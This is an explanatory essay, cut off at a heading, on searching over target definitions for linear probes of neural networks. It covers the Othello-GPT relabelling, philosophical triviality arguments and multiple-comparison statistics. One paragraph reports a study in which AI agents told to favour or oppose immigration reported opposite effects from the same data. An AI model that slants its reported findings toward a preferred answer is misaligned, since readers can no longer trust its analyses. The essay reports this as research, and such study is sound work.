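# Searching over candidate target variables for linear probes without overfitting the result

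## Why a linear probe can fail on one definition of a variable and succeed on another

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that researchers train to predict a variable, such as a word's part of speech or the arrangement of pieces in a board game, from the internal state of a neural network. They use it to find out whether the network carries information about that variable and how accessible that information is. The result depends on how the researcher defines the variable as well as on the network, and a researcher who gets a poor score under one definition will often try another. This search can uncover real structure, but it can also produce a good score that has little to do with the network.

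The networks are stacks of layers that take in a sequence, such as words or the moves of a game. At each layer and each position in the sequence, they hold a vector of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands of them, called activations. The probe's only input is these activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes the set-up using two functions. The original model f maps an input to an output, and the probe g maps the activations of f at one layer to some property z. Researchers train f first, freeze it, and then train g. The score of g therefore measures how well g can predict z from the activations, but doesn't show whether f uses that information.

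A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant: prediction = w·h + b, where h is the vector of activations. If the target is a category, the probe computes one such sum per category and picks the largest. It cannot multiply two activations together, or change the weight on one activation depending on the value of another. A nonlinear probe can. It is usually a small two-layer network that takes several weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero (an operation called ReLU), and takes weighted sums of the results. People often deliberately choose the weaker linear probe, since, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out, a probe that can approximate any function may succeed because of its own power, whatever the activations contain.

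Researchers score a probe by fitting its weights on training data and testing it on held-out data. The usual score is accuracy (the share of correct answers) for categories and R² for numerical targets. R² equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's summed squared errors to the summed squared deviations of the target from its mean. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that does only as well as always guessing the mean has an R² of 0. On held-out data, R² is negative if the probe does worse than that.

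A researcher must choose a property before training a probe to predict it, which Belinkov counts among the method's limitations. The labels or numbers that the probe is trained to predict are the target variable, and each way of defining that variable is a target parameterization. A linear probe can score near-perfectly on one parameterization and badly on another, even when both describe the same fact about the world. The best-known example comes from a board game.

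### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some computation.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network, with eight layers and 512 activations at each position, on 20 million Othello games of random legal play. The network had to predict each move from the preceding moves alone, without being given the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network untrained. The paper then tested whether the activations encoded the state of the board.

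Li and colleagues trained probes to label every square black, white or empty, and held out a fifth of the data for testing. The linear probes had error rates between 20.4% and 23.1%, depending on the layer. That is poor, because linear probes on a network with random weights had error rates of only 26.7% to 28.9%. (Always answering "empty" is wrong about 53% of the time. The paper's footnote gives 47% as the error, but that must be the accuracy, since on average about 30 of the 64 squares are empty.) Two-layer probes did far better, with 11.3% error after the first layer and 1.7% after the seventh, while on the random network their error stayed above 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

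This was, and still is, a standard reading of the numbers. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same rule, that a large gap between linear and nonlinear probes would indicate a nonlinear representation. Even so, researchers disagreed about the Othello result. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of something linear, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected the representation to be entirely nonlinear.

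Neel Nanda's post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (March 2023) showed that Olah was right. Nanda examined the network before he compared definitions. He took two games that differed only in their latest move, which made one square a legal next move in the first game but not in the second, and looked for the parts of the network that distinguished the two cases. Copying the value of a single neuron from one run into the other recovered 75% of the difference. He then took the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, at which that neuron was most active, and averaged the boards in three ways: by whether a square was occupied, by the colour of its disc, and by colour with the sign reversed on every other move. The third average showed a clear pattern in which one square always held an opponent's disc and its diagonal neighbour always held a disc of the player to move.

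While studying Othello-GPT, Neel Nanda wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". He trained one linear probe on odd-numbered moves, when black is to play, and another on even-numbered moves. Both worked almost perfectly, and the weights of one were nearly the negatives of the other's. Chris Olah later suggested the tidier labels "my colour" and "their colour".

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, turned this into a single probe on Li's original network. They relabelled each square as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" meant black on odd moves and white on even moves, and tested the probe on 1,000 held-out games. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a new network of the same size and got nearly the same figures. In their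 network, accuracy on the new labels rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% from the sixth layer on.

| Study | Probe | Labels | Accuracy, worst to best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | linear | black/white/empty | 76.9–79.6% |
| Li and colleagues | nonlinear | black/white/empty | 88.7–98.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | linear | black/white/empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | nonlinear | black/white/empty | 63.4–98.7% |
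| Nanda and colleagues | linear | mine/yours/empty | 90.9–99.6% |
| Hazineh and colleagues | linear | black/white/empty | 74.9–75.8% |
| Hazineh and colleagues | linear | mine/yours/empty | 90.8–99.5% |

A linear probe on the new labels thus beats a nonlinear probe on the old ones. The information also seems to be confined to the directions the linear probe uses. A later paper, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), reports a mine/yours/empty probe that reached 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 test games. When the two directions it used for each square were erased, a new probe trained on what remained reached only 33% accuracy, which is chance level for three classes.

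### The arithmetic of colour and turn

A little algebra shows why the relabelling matters so much. Take one occupied square. Let m be +1 if the disc on it belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Write the colour of the disc as c, with +1 for black and −1 for white. Then c = m·t, and there are four cases:

| m (whose disc) | t (whose turn) | c = m·t (colour) |
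|---|---|---|
| +1 (mover's) | +1 (black) | +1 (black) |
| +1 (mover's) | −1 (white) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (opponent's) | +1 (black) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (opponent's) | −1 (white) | +1 (black) |

Suppose the activations carry m and t but nothing else that bears on colour, and the four cases are equally likely. A linear probe can then compute any sum s = a·m + b·t + k. Because c averages zero, the covariance of s with c is the average of c·s. Since c = m·t and m² = t² = 1, we have c·m = t and c·t = m. The average of c·s is therefore a times the average of t, plus b times the average of m, plus k times the average of c. All three averages are zero, so the covariance is zero whatever the weights. The best least-squares prediction of colour is the constant 0, with an R² of 0. A linear probe can predict m with an R² of 1 by setting a = 1 and b = k = 0.

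Zero correlation does not imply chance accuracy. A line can separate one corner of a square from the other three, so a rule such as "black only if m and t are both +1" gets three of the four cases right. But a probe fitted by logistic regression, the standard method for categories, will not find that rule here. Its loss is smallest when all the weights are zero, so it assigns a probability of 50% to each color in every case.

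The accuracy of about 75% for colour in the real network has a different source, the empty squares. A square is empty if nobody has played there, which is easy to read linearly. Nanda and colleagues' probe told empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy before the end of the first layer. A probe that gets the 47% of squares that are empty right and guesses the colour of the other 53% at random scores about 73.5%, close to what Nanda and Hazineh measured. Cruder cues could account for the remaining few points. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that knowing who placed each disc, and ignoring all flips, is enough for 80% accuracy.

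The same algebra explains why the nonlinear probes succeed. A two-layer probe with two hidden units can compute ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1. This equals |m + t| − 1, which is +1 when m and t agree and −1 when they differ, so it equals the colour. Nanda guessed that Li's probe had learned something like this, but he did not inspect the probe to check. His two half-probes are also consistent with the algebra. Colour equals m on odd moves, where t is +1, and −m on even moves, so a single linear probe trained on both halves has to average a set of weights with its own negative.

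The linear probes failed on colour because the network has no direction that represents "black". The old conclusion was right about that, but wrong that the network has no linear code for the board. Anyone who knows the number of moves played can convert mine/yours into black/white and back without loss, so the two definitions carry the same information given the turn. A gap between linear and nonlinear probes is therefore specific to one network and one definition of the target, and cannot show that the network lacks a linear code for the same facts under another definition.

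The same problem can arise outside games with turns. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two bodies. They ask whether that is a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, and suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. The failure would be much harder to spot here than in Othello, where the wrong definition lowers accuracy by a quarter. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear probe given only the square predicts distance with an R² of about 0.94, a few hundredths below a perfect score. A researcher comparing several powers and logarithms would be choosing among scores that all look good.

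### How many definitions may one try?

The mine/yours definition looks inevitable in hindsight. The rules for a legal move mention only one's own discs and the opponent's, as Hazineh and colleagues note, and the network has to predict moves for both sides in turn. Anyone could have made that argument in 2022, but the new labels came from a failed probe followed by a look at one neuron. There is nothing wrong with choosing a definition after seeing the data, but you can't tell from the 99% accuracy how many other definitions somebody might have tried on the way. By Nanda's account the number was very small, but the published accuracy could have been the same if it had been five hundred.

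In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that no result can refute the claim that networks represent some features linearly, because its defender can always redefine the feature afterwards. They want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data, which would make it testable. This requirement does not limit how many definitions a researcher may try before a successful probe stops being evidence. The right limit depends on which of two dangers is present.

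A definition can succeed by luck when the test set is small. Suppose a researcher tries a hundred yes-or-no definitions, all unrelated to the activations, and tests each on 100 held-out examples. Each definition has about a 2.8% chance of scoring 60% or better. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 94%. More test data fixes this. On 10,000 examples, 60% would be twenty standard deviations above chance, and no search of realistic length would reach it by luck. Luck also can't explain the Othello result, where accuracy rose by more than twenty points over a thousand test games with dozens of positions each.

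The other danger is a candidate family so flexible that some member of it must succeed. The candidate family is the set of all parameterizations that the search could have returned, including those the researcher tried and dropped. Mine/yours multiplies the colour of a disc by a sign that alternates from move to move. Suppose the search could instead choose that sign separately for every position in every game. Then, for any weighted sum of the activations, it could choose each sign so that the product matches the sign of the sum. The resulting "variable" is a relabelling of disc colour that a linear probe reads perfectly, even in a network with random weights. Nobody would propose this openly, but a formula with enough adjustable parts can approach it. More data doesn't help, because the signs are chosen to make the label readable in every new game too. A rich enough set of activations causes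 similar trouble. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that even random features allow a linear readout of almost any smooth variable, once there are enough of them.

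## Deciding what a linear result would show

A successful linear probe is evidence about a network only if the probe could have failed. A probe for a fixed target such as disc colour can fail, but a researcher who can redefine the target without limit will eventually find one that a linear probe fits.

If any function of the world may serve as a target, then every network has perfectly linear representations. For any weights w, even random ones, the quantity w·h is linear in the activations h. The network computes h from its input by a fixed procedure, so w·h is also a function of the situation the input describes, provided the situation includes everything in the input, such as the order of the moves in a game. A probe with weights w predicts this function with an R² of 1, on new data as well as old.

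One might answer that z is a useless target, since it need not contain what the researcher wanted to know. But a target can contain exactly that and still be rigged. Suppose the world has two independent quantities, u and v, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a layer stores them in two activations:

h₁ = u

h₂ = v + 3u²

This encoding loses no information, because v = h₂ − 3h₁², but a linear probe for v does badly. The first activation doesn't help, since u is uncorrelated with both v and u². The R² is therefore the share of the variance of h₂ that comes from v. The variance of v is 1/3 and that of 3u² is 9 × (1/5 − 1/9) = 4/5, so R² = (1/3) / (1/3 + 4/5) = 5/17, or about 0.29.

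Now let the target be v′ = v + 3u². A linear probe recovers v′ perfectly from h₂, and the pair (u, v′) carries the same information as (u, v), because v = v′ − 3u². A researcher can find such variables for any encoding that maps different states to different activations, by using the activations themselves as the variables. Finding that the state is linear under some parameterization therefore shows only that the network has retained the information.

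Yet v′ may be a discovery. If u is the velocity of a body and v is its height, then v′ = v + 3u² is its total energy in suitable units, and it would be interesting to find that a network represented energy. If u is someone's age and v is their income, v′ is meaningless. The formula is the same in both cases, so telling a discovery from a trick requires information beyond the formula.

### Older versions of the argument

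In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman raised the same problem against Bertrand Russell, who had held that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired so that related members of one match related members of the other. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a set of dots, one for each person, with lines joining the dots of people who know each other. But for any structure, every collection with the right number of members has some relation with that structure. Learning that the world has a particular structure under some relation therefore tells us only how many things it contains. The equivalent for a probe is learning only which states the activations distinguish.

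Newman tried to rescue Russell by excluding "fictitious" relations, which are mere lists of pairs, but found this too easy to get around. For example, a relation might join a thing named a to each of three others named α, β and γ. As a list it is fictitious, but "denoted by letters of different alphabets" picks out the same pairs and is a real relation. Admitting only "important" relations didn't help either, because he could find no criterion of importance for relations when we know only what they join. Newman concluded that one must name a definite relation first and then ask about its structure. He added that even with a well-chosen class of permitted relations, someone would still have to show that some structures can't be produced by any relation in the class.

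The philosopher Nelson Goodman's example is a made-up colour, "grue". Something is grue if people observe it before some future time t and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so past observations fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but that isn't enough to rule it out, because someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green by the same formula, as grue before t and bleen afterwards.

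"Mine" in Othello has the same structure as "grue", because it means black on black's turn and white on white's turn. The definition of "black" in terms of "mine" and "yours" also switches with the turn. Someone who thinks in colours and excludes gerrymandered predicates would therefore have rejected "mine", which was the right target variable.

Hilary Putnam applied the argument to computation in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He argued that a rock implements every finite automaton, meaning every machine that moves between a finite number of states by fixed rules. For a machine that alternates between states A and B, he considers a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so Putnam can call its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A and the rest B. Under this labeling, the rock goes through the sequence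 ABABABA.

Chalmers (1996) replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that the rock matches only a single run of the machine. He did not object that such groupings are unnatural, since he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states. A real implementation must also get the other runs right, so that if it had been in state C it would have moved to D. He then found that this requirement is too weak, because any object with a reliable clock and a dial can meet it for every automaton that takes no inputs if one assigns the machine's states to combinations of clock and dial readings. So Chalmers also required the machine's state to have several components, each in a separate part of the object, with the rules holding for every combination of them. A fake implementation is then possible only in principle, since one with three components triples in size at every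 step and after a hundred steps is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, made a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of such a machine as it runs.

For probes, the equivalent of Putnam's rock is a target defined by a lookup table over one dataset. Testing on new inputs rules out that target but not w·h, which is linear in h for every input the network could receive. Chalmers's requirement of separate components is more useful because it suggests testing whether several variables can be read at once and whether each can be changed without changing the others. Without some such restriction on the mapping, one can match almost any neural network to any algorithm.

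### Restrictions on the target

An obvious restriction is that people must be able to compute the target from the world without consulting the activations. Mine/yours passes, since anyone can work it out from a record of the game. A target that can be obtained only by running the network and computing w·h fails, which at least stops the result from being true by definition. But a network is itself a long formula. In the small example, reading the second activation and computing v + 3u² both give h₂, because they are the same function. Newman's alphabets are another example of this. A search that scores thousands of formulas against the activations can also end up close to w·h without anyone writing w·h down. A stricter rule would forbid using the activations to choose the target, but it would have ruled out the Othello labels, which came from failed probes and a neuron.

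Simplicity is a better filter, but it depends on the language used to describe the targets. Suppose a researcher allows ten symbols and formulas of at most five symbols. There are 111,110 such strings, most of them meaningless, while there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label a thousand inputs yes or no. Nearly all labelings have no short formula, so it would be surprising if a short formula matched what an arbitrary direction in the activations encodes. But which targets have short formulas depends on the ten symbols. If "grue" is one of them, grue is as simple as a target can be. In a language with symbols for energy and velocity but not height, height needs a longer formula than energy. Description length, which measures simplicity in bits, also depends on the choice of language.

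Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the best explanation of a network depends on the concepts the interpreter starts with, and that handing the choice to an algorithm doesn't avoid this. For example, a sparse autoencoder learns without labels to split activations into many rarely active features, but anyone who uses one has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. So I think requiring target variables to be simple limits the search if the researcher fixes the language for describing them beforehand and nobody adds symbols during the search.

 

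Another restriction is to require one rule for many variables. In Othello, the alternating sign applies to all 64 squares, so the high average accuracy could not have come from picking a convenient definition for each square. A researcher can also test the rule by choosing it on some squares and trying it on the others. The variables must share the same formula, including all its constants, because "for each variable, use whichever version the probe reads best" could also be called one rule, yet it allows a different definition for each variable. Even then, the restriction can reject true findings, since a network might store squared distances but the logarithms of temperatures.

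A target may also follow from theory. Mechanics gives a reason to try v + 3u² if u is velocity and v is height, but not if u is age and v is income. A prediction from theory is strong evidence if somebody wrote it down before the search, but much weaker if they made it afterwards, because people are good at finding reasons for a formula that has just worked. Theories also tend to permit several targets. Mechanics includes velocity, momentum and kinetic energy, but doesn't determine which of them a network will store.

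The remaining proposal is that the right target is the one in the form that later layers use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three criteria from the philosopher Harding for when activations represent a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property, so that a probe can succeed. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. Third, misrepresentation must be possible, so copying the information from another input should make the network more likely to treat the present input as having the property when it doesn't.

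These criteria rule out information that a probe can read but the network doesn't use, which no restriction on formulas can do. They don't guarantee that the target is meaningful. A neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of activations, w·h, which the network uses even if nobody can describe it in terms of the world. A single intervention also can't distinguish two targets that carry the same information. In any one Othello position, changing a disc from "mine" to "yours" also changes its colour. Distinguishing the two targets requires comparing positions, because the same change to the activations means "mine" on every move but "black" on only half of them.

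### Two ways to avoid depending on coordinates

All these restrictions concern how people describe the target, but the description of the activations is arbitrary too. Two networks can give identical outputs while holding different activations, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves how much the activations can differ at the last layer. The output scores there are Λh, where h is the vector of activations and Λ is a matrix of weights. Suppose a second network with the same number of activations has scores Λ\*h\* that equal Λh for every input. If both matrices have full rank and the activations span the whole space, then h\* = Mh for a single invertible matrix M. If the scores also include added constants, the activations may differ by a shift as well. A linear map plus a shift is called an affine change.

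The paper proposes that a family of probes should be stable under such changes, meaning that if one probe in the family computes a score from h, some probe in the family should compute the same score from the changed activations. Linear probes with a constant term meet this condition. Probes restricted to a single activation do not, because rotating the activations can spread the same information over two. The paper also requires the family to be a linear space with finitely many dimensions, so that it can't fit every possible target. Apart from the family containing only zero, the only families that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, and linear probes are the degree-1 case. On 512 activations, a linear probe has 513 coefficients, while a general degree-2 probe has 131,841.

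This is a good reason to prefer linear probes to an arbitrary alternative, though the proof covers only the final layer. The argument doesn't answer the triviality objection, because it doesn't restrict the target. Even w·h passes, because it remains perfectly readable after an affine change of the activations. The degree a probe needs also depends on the target. A probe needs degree 2 to read disc colour from mine/yours and the turn, but only degree 1 to read mine/yours itself. In the small example, v needs degree 2 and v′ needs degree 1.

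Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoid coordinates on the side of the target. They start from a rule φ that assigns each input to a state, such as an Othello board. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a small set of labelled inputs, and look at its predictions for other inputs. Repeating this with many random labellings gives two measures:

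- R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction.
- D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is 1 minus the probability that two inputs in different states get the same prediction.

A network that always predicts 1 gets a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, so both metrics are needed. They depend only on whether two states are equal, not on how the states are written down. Switching from black/white to mine/yours therefore doesn't change either metric, as long as the state includes the player to move.

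For Othello, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned each network on 100 datasets of 100 examples. They used openings that reordered the same moves, so a network could not score well just by recognising reorderings. They compared networks already trained to predict moves with networks that began fine-tuning from random weights. The scores below are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table covers the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-style models, and four types of network that process a sequence step by step.

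| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

After training on Othello, the transformer was no better at treating identical boards alike (R-IB) and worse at telling different boards apart (D-IB). The other four networks also got worse on D-IB, although they improved on R-IB. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tended to treat different boards as the same when they allowed the same legal moves, which likely explains the drop in D-IB. The set of legal moves is therefore an alternative to the board as a description of the state, and one that the training task suggests.

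These figures don't contradict the success of the mine/yours probe, because R-IB and D-IB test a different property, whether the network uses the board state when it learns something new from a few examples. The networks also differed, and Vafa's chose legal moves about 90% of the time, less often than Li's. The measures still have practical relevance, since networks that scored better on them also did better when fine-tuned on real functions of the board, such as which colour has more discs.

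Because R-IB and D-IB do not depend on coordinates, they cannot show whether a network stores mine/yours or black/white, which is what someone searching for a target wants to know. The researcher still has to choose φ, and the board and the set of legal moves are different choices. For continuous quantities, the test depends on coordinates again, because two measured states are almost never equal and the researcher needs some notion of similarity. In their experiment on planetary orbits, Vafa and colleagues used labels that were linear functions of positions, velocities and masses, so writing the state differently would have given a different test.

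### What to fix before the search

No single restriction is enough, so a researcher has to replace "linear under some parameterization" with a claim about a particular family of targets, and define that family in writing before looking at any scores. The definition should list the basic quantities, the operations that may combine them and the longest formula allowed. It should also state which parts of a formula every variable must share and which information a target has to preserve, so that the search can't succeed by switching to an easier question. The researcher also has to specify the network, the layer, the type of probe and the score that will count as success, since 0.94 may be high enough for some purposes but not for others.

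For Othello, a short list of candidate targets could have come from three quantities with values +1 and −1: the colour of a disc now (c), its colour when first placed (p), and whose turn it is (t). If multiplication is the only operation allowed and every square uses the same formula, repeated factors cancel, leaving seven candidates: c, p, t, cp, ct, pt and cpt. Mine/yours is ct, cp shows whether a disc has changed colour an odd number of times, and pt shows whether the player to move placed it. With so few candidates, there is little room to get a successful probe just by trying many targets.

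Newman's last demand applies even to a family this small, so the researcher needs evidence that the search can fail. Testing the same seven targets on a network with random weights would provide some. The family also limits what a failure can establish. If someone had left out t, so that only c, p and cp remained, and all three had scored badly, they could have concluded only that the network has no linear code for those three. Li and colleagues tested only c, so their result applies only to c.

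## Listing the candidates and counting the comparisons

A search over the seven Othello targets usually involves far more than seven comparisons. The researcher also chooses which layer to read, which moves and games to include, how strongly to regularise the probe (penalise large weights so that it fits less noise) and how to score it. If the researcher reports only the best result, every combination they tried gave a useless target another chance to do well by luck.

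When every option can be combined with every other, the number of comparisons is the product of the number of options for each choice. For example, a search might cover seven targets, eight layers, two sets of moves (all moves or only those in the second half of the game), two sets of games (all games or only those that fill the board), three regularisation strengths and two scores. That makes 7 × 8 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 1,344 comparisons. In a language model, the researcher chooses which tokens (words or pieces of words) to read the activations at, instead of which moves.

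Multiplying the options together can overcount the specifications. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicurious*, a guide to this kind of listing, that options which are defensible separately may not be defensible together. Other combinations are duplicates. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) listed the ways to search GPT-2 small, an early language model, for the parts responsible for one behaviour. Multiplying all the options gives 23,520 specifications. But two of the seven methods for switching off a component ignore the choice of replacement data, so Mahale counted each combination that used those methods once instead of four times, which left 18,480. Among the specifications that yielded a result, 73.2% of pairs led to different statements about how the network works.

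A choice adds to the count only if it can depend on the score that the researcher will report. Setting the regularisation for each target using the training data alone makes the procedure more elaborate but adds no comparisons. Candidates dropped after early pilot runs do count, though few readers will know about them unless the paper lists them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, gives six standards for probing studies, including control tasks and stability across random seeds, but does not include the number of comparisons.

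### Analyses that nobody ran

The count should also include some analyses that were never run but would have been if the data had been different. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish running many tests and reporting the best from running a single test that the data suggested. They think researchers in psychology mostly do the second, and that it invalidates the reported p-values even though nobody tried many tests to find a good result.

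One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study that found women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. The researchers said they had set out to test exactly that hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believed them. But a difference in red alone, or in pink alone, would also have fit the theory, as would a difference under several other definitions of peak fertility. This study compared days 6 to 14 of the cycle with all other days, while another study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25.

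A p-value can depend on tests the researcher never ran. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and that probability depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. Suppose a researcher has twenty definitions, all unrelated to the activations, plots the average activations for each, and trains a probe only on the one with the clearest pattern. If the plots include the test data and rank the definitions as the probes would, the outcome is the same as training twenty probes and reporting the best. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for the objection that researchers should report what they found, whatever led them there, but anyone who accepts that objection has to give up the p-value.

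We can sometimes count the definitions a researcher would have tried if earlier results had been different. Suppose a researcher tries ten definitions in turn, choosing each one after the first according to whether the previous one did well or badly. The researcher trains only ten probes, but the first result could have led to either of two second definitions, those to any of four third definitions, and so on, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 definitions. The total is much larger if the researcher reacts to exact scores instead of pass or fail. In practice nobody can list them all, so the best available count is the size of a candidate family fixed beforehand.

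Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much ordinary flexibility matters. They simulated experiments with 20 observations in each of two conditions, drawing all the numbers from the same normal distribution so that any difference was luck. A single test at the usual 5% level is wrong 5% of the time. They then allowed the simulated researcher some freedom and recorded how often at least one analysis came out significant in 15,000 samples:

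- choosing between two correlated outcome measures or their average: 9.5%
- adding ten observations per condition if the first test failed: 7.7%
- controlling for gender, or looking for an interaction with it: 11.7%
- running three conditions and dropping one if convenient: 12.6%
- all four together: 60.7%

*False-Positive Psychology* also used such freedoms in an experiment with real students, and "found" that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made them almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.04).

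AI agents have made this kind of search fast and cheap. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a survey dataset and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and reported one. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Miao and colleagues gave every agent the same instruction to be rigorous, but described some as favouring immigration and others as opposing it. The two groups reported opposite effects. The gap shrank when Miao and colleagues randomly broke the link between immigration and attitudes in the data, but the reported effects were still opposite. The agents logged every model they fitted, which human researchers rarely do.

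### How good the best useless target looks

If each of K independent tests has a probability α of a false positive, the probability of at least one, called the family-wise error, is

1 − (1 − α)^K.

For α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 30% with the seven Othello targets, 64% with 20 candidates and over 99.99% with 200. The formula can also be solved for the number of independent tests that would produce the same false-positive rate as a flexible analysis. The 60.7% in the simulations corresponds to about 18 independent tests, although there are 72 ways to combine the analysis options. The number is lower because those analyses overlapped heavily, and tests that tend to succeed or fail together give fewer chances of a false positive.

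It helps to know how high the winning score will be as well as how often something passes. Take a yes-or-no target with as many yeses as noes, unrelated to the activations, and a probe trained on other data. Its accuracy on n independent test items averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5/√n. The chance that a normally distributed score lies more than z standard deviations above its mean is very roughly e^(−z²/2). Among K scores, about one will be that high when e^(−z²/2) = 1/K, so the best score should be about

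σ√(2 ln K)

above 0.5. This overshoots for realistic K. With 200 candidates the formula gives 3.26σ, while the exact average for the best of 200 normal scores is 2.75σ. On 1,000 test items σ is 0.0158, so a researcher who tries 200 useless definitions should expect the best to reach 0.543. On 100,000 items it should reach only 0.504. The table uses the exact averages.

| Useless candidates tried | Best score, in σ above 0.5 | Expected best accuracy, 1,000 items | Expected best accuracy, 100,000 items |
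|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.524 | 0.502 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.543 | 0.504 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.561 | 0.506 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.577 | 0.508 |

Going from 200 candidates to a million adds less than four points on the small test set and less than half a point on the large one. A larger test set therefore protects against lucky results much more than a shorter list of candidates does.

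A related bound covers candidates that are correlated or that really do work to some degree. For one probe fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²). For K probes the probability that any of them does so is at most K times as large. Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by more than

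ε = √((ln K + ln 1/δ) / 2n).

With K = 200, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.064. For the researcher who tried ten definitions in turn, ε is 0.051 if we count only those ten and 0.070 if we count all 1,023 in the tree. The forking paths matter, but correcting for them adds little to ε here because ε depends on K only through its logarithm. With 100,000 items, ε would be under one percentage point even for the 111,110 strings of up to five symbols from the earlier example. The bound becomes useless for a family containing every yes-or-no labelling of 1,000 items. That family has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members, which makes ε 0.59, and accuracy can't exceed chance by more than 0.5.

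### Tokens are not independent observations

All these formulas depend on n, which is easy to inflate. A thousand Othello games have about 60,000 positions with 64 squares each, which gives 3.8 million labels. But successive boards in a game are nearly identical, so a probe that gets a square wrong on one move is likely to get it wrong on the next. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives a similar example of an engineer who simulates a million network packets in one run and treats them as a million experiments. This mistake is called pseudoreplication. The safe remedy is to compute one score per run, or per game here, and treat those scores as the data.

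If each game supplies m labels, and ρ is the correlation between the probe being right on one label and on another from the same game, then a standard formula makes N labels equivalent to about N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For a single square over 1,000 games, N is 60,000 and m is 60. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number is just under 2,000, and the expected best accuracy among 200 useless definitions rises from 0.506 to 0.531. If ρ is 1, the effective number is exactly the number of games. The bound above still holds if n is the number of games and each game contributes the share of its labels that the probe gets right.

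The same applies to words from one document or questions put to one simulated person. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) intervened on a language model's activations, using 240 test items for each type of demographic group. The items came from 12 pairs of groups with 20 questions each, so Robbani computed p-values from the 12 pairs.

### Three corrections

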